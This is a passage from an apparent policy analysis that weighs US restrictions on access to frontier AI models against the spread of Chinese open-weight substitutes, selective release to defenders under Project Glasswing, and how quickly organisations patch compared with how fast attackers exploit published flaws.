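The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, argued in July that ad hoc American controls on models could help China. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls cut the revenue American companies need for their next products and encourage buyers to accept an inferior substitute. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries worried about losing access may turn away from American AI, probably towards Chinese models. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, says some European and Asian customers are already looking elsewhere, partly because nobody can suddenly withdraw an open model.

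None of them measures how many customers left because of the June order. Chinese models were also cheap and improving fast, so a company that adopted Kimi K3 in July may have had other reasons. The link to hacking is even weaker. If a German company runs Kimi K3 in its own data centre, Beijing sees none of its prompts and earns little from it. China's security services would gain more if foreign customers used Chinese developers' servers, where the prompts might reveal weaknesses in those customers' networks.

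Chinese models are also an imperfect fallback, since either Beijing or Washington could restrict them. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) points out that if the United States limited the use of Chinese models at home and asked its allies to do the same, one government would control both a country's main supply of models and its fallback.

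That leaves allies the option of building their own models, as Europe built Galileo when it could not be sure of access to GPS. Mistral, the French company many are counting on, was reportedly in talks in June to raise $3.5 billion, a month after Anthropic raised $65 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with limited means gets more protection from spending on basic security than from spending the same amount on training an advanced model. If restrictions push allies into national programmes that never catch up, the waste could hurt their defence more than losing Fable for 19 days did. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other and run models locally.

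### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic had already tried another kind of restriction with Project Glasswing, launched with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The project gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. The first partners were mostly large technology companies, and more than 40 other organisations got access. According to IAPS, Anthropic promised $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

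At the estimated price of $425 for 100 million tokens, those credits would buy about 24 trillion tokens, 24 times as many as the 10,000 intrusion attempts in the worked example would use. Huawei's Horinger site could process 24 trillion tokens in three or four days with the model in that example, if its chips ran efficiently. The partners' advantage over China therefore came from the quality of the model, and that advantage would last only until China had a model as good.

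A list of approved users is harder to evade than a list of barred countries. A relay can open many ordinary accounts, but it can't easily pass for a maker of operating systems. Selective release also lets the developer watch how each customer uses the model. Its weakness is that whoever chooses the customers can leave out important defenders, who are then restricted along with the attackers. IAPS found no sign that the first partners included Siemens, Rockwell or Schneider Electric, whose equipment controls factories and power grids. Volunteers who maintain open-source software were also poorly served, though millions of products depend on their code.

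The June order disrupted this arrangement by cutting off vetted users of Mythos 5 along with everyone else, and it kept some foreign partners waiting into July. A government that wants defenders to have a head start would exempt vetted users from the first day.

### How long repairs take

A head start helps defenders only if they can find a flaw, write a fix and install it before attackers catch up. Mythos Preview came out in April, and by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the later Mythos 5 on simulated networks, so the lead for that kind of work was about seven months. If finding a flaw and writing a fix took two months, five would be left for installation. An operator that patches every quarter would finish in time, while one that patches once a year would have about a 42 per cent chance (5 ÷ 12) of doing so.

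Many operators of industrial equipment are slow to install security fixes. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations cited by IAPS, those in most sectors installed fixes quarterly or less often. Forty-eight per cent blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and 47 per cent feared stopping their operations. Manufacturers no longer write fixes for some old machines, so a head start of any length does not help the owners of those machines.

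Attackers have become much faster at using published flaws. The average time between disclosure and confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. This average covers about 3,500 flaws for which somebody produced an exploit, so it overstates the danger from a typical flaw, which attackers may ignore.

Some arithmetic shows who suffers from the change. Suppose an organisation installs all waiting fixes every *T* days, that fixes appear at random times in between, and that attackers need *e* days to exploit each flaw after its disclosure. If *e* is shorter than *T*, the average time for which the organisation is open to attack is:

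exposure = (T − e)² ÷ 2T

| How often the organisation patches | Average exposure if exploits take 23 days | If they take 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | None | Under an hour |
| Every week | None | 3 days |
| Every month | 1 day | 14 days |
| Every quarter | 25 days | 44 days |
| Every year | 160 days | 182 days |

Organizations that patch monthly were nearly safe at the speed of attacks in 2025, but they no longer are. Those that patch yearly were already in trouble and are only slightly worse off now.

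Attackers can learn where a flaw was from each fix that Glasswing's partners publish, and for many flaws they can write the exploit with a model that is already public. The seven-month lead doesn't protect a hospital that is slow to install fixes from those exploits. Many new fixes at once may even make the hospital less safe for a while, because the same staff must deal with more published flaws. The hospital would still be worse off if a hostile state found the flaws first and told nobody.

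The lead helps defenders most when writing the exploit is too hard for the attacker's model, as it was for Kimi K3 with Chrome's V8 engine in July. For software like that, defenders have months to install a fix after it is published, and a browser that updates itself needs only days.

### When restriction is worth the cost

The best argument for restriction is that it gives time to defenders who can use it. Even a few months allow the makers of browsers, phones and cloud services to repair products that billions of people use, and most of those products update automatically. Hackers who can't get the best model have to spend more tokens or more skilled labour on the same target. If they use an older American model instead, its developer can still monitor them.

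The threat of restriction also changed Anthropic's behaviour. After the June order, it promised the government earlier access for testing and round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting bypasses. It also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a bypass is. One of the four proposed criteria is how much the bypass adds to what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do. An official who had applied that test to Amazon's report on 12 June might not have sent the letter.

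A restriction loses most of its effect once a good substitute exists, and substitutes now arrive within months. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Even if they are right, a delay can give a company that patches quickly enough time to protect itself. Restrictions also damage foreign users' trust, which is harder to recover than lost time. A foreign hospital that loses access to a model once has to plan for losing it again, even if Washington restores access.

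Whether restricting access hurts attackers more than defenders depends mainly on whether defenders keep the model while attackers go without it. Under Glasswing this was mostly the case, at least for defenders that were large technology companies. During the June shutdown neither side had Fable, but hackers still had their substitutes, and allies lost confidence in their supplier. On the evidence so far, the June order hurt defenders more than attackers, though it did little direct harm to either. Selective release probably hurts attackers more, provided that the people who maintain critical equipment are included and can install the repairs.

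### What would settle the question

Because Glasswing did not include every software maker, researchers could compare products whose makers had Mythos Preview from April with products whose makers did not, counting the previously unknown flaws that attackers exploit in each group. If the head start worked, the count for the first group should fall relative to the second after November, when a comparable open-weight model became available. The products would have to be similar in other ways, since browsers attract more attackers than factory controllers do. Researchers would also benefit from knowing what share of vulnerable machines had each fix by the day the open model appeared, which companies with self-updating software already track.

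The best evidence on the June order is in AI companies' records. Anthropic could check whether accounts it later linked to hacking slowed down between 12 June and 1 July or carried on with Opus. It could also compare the shares of foreign and American customers who came back to Fable. A lower return rate among foreigners would be a sign of lost trust, though some may have left because of the stricter filter. National counts of cyberattacks would be little use because they vary too much from month to month to show the effect of a 19-day interruption.

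The cost of duplicated programmes will take years to appear. Allied budgets will show whether governments fund national models in addition to basic security or instead of it.
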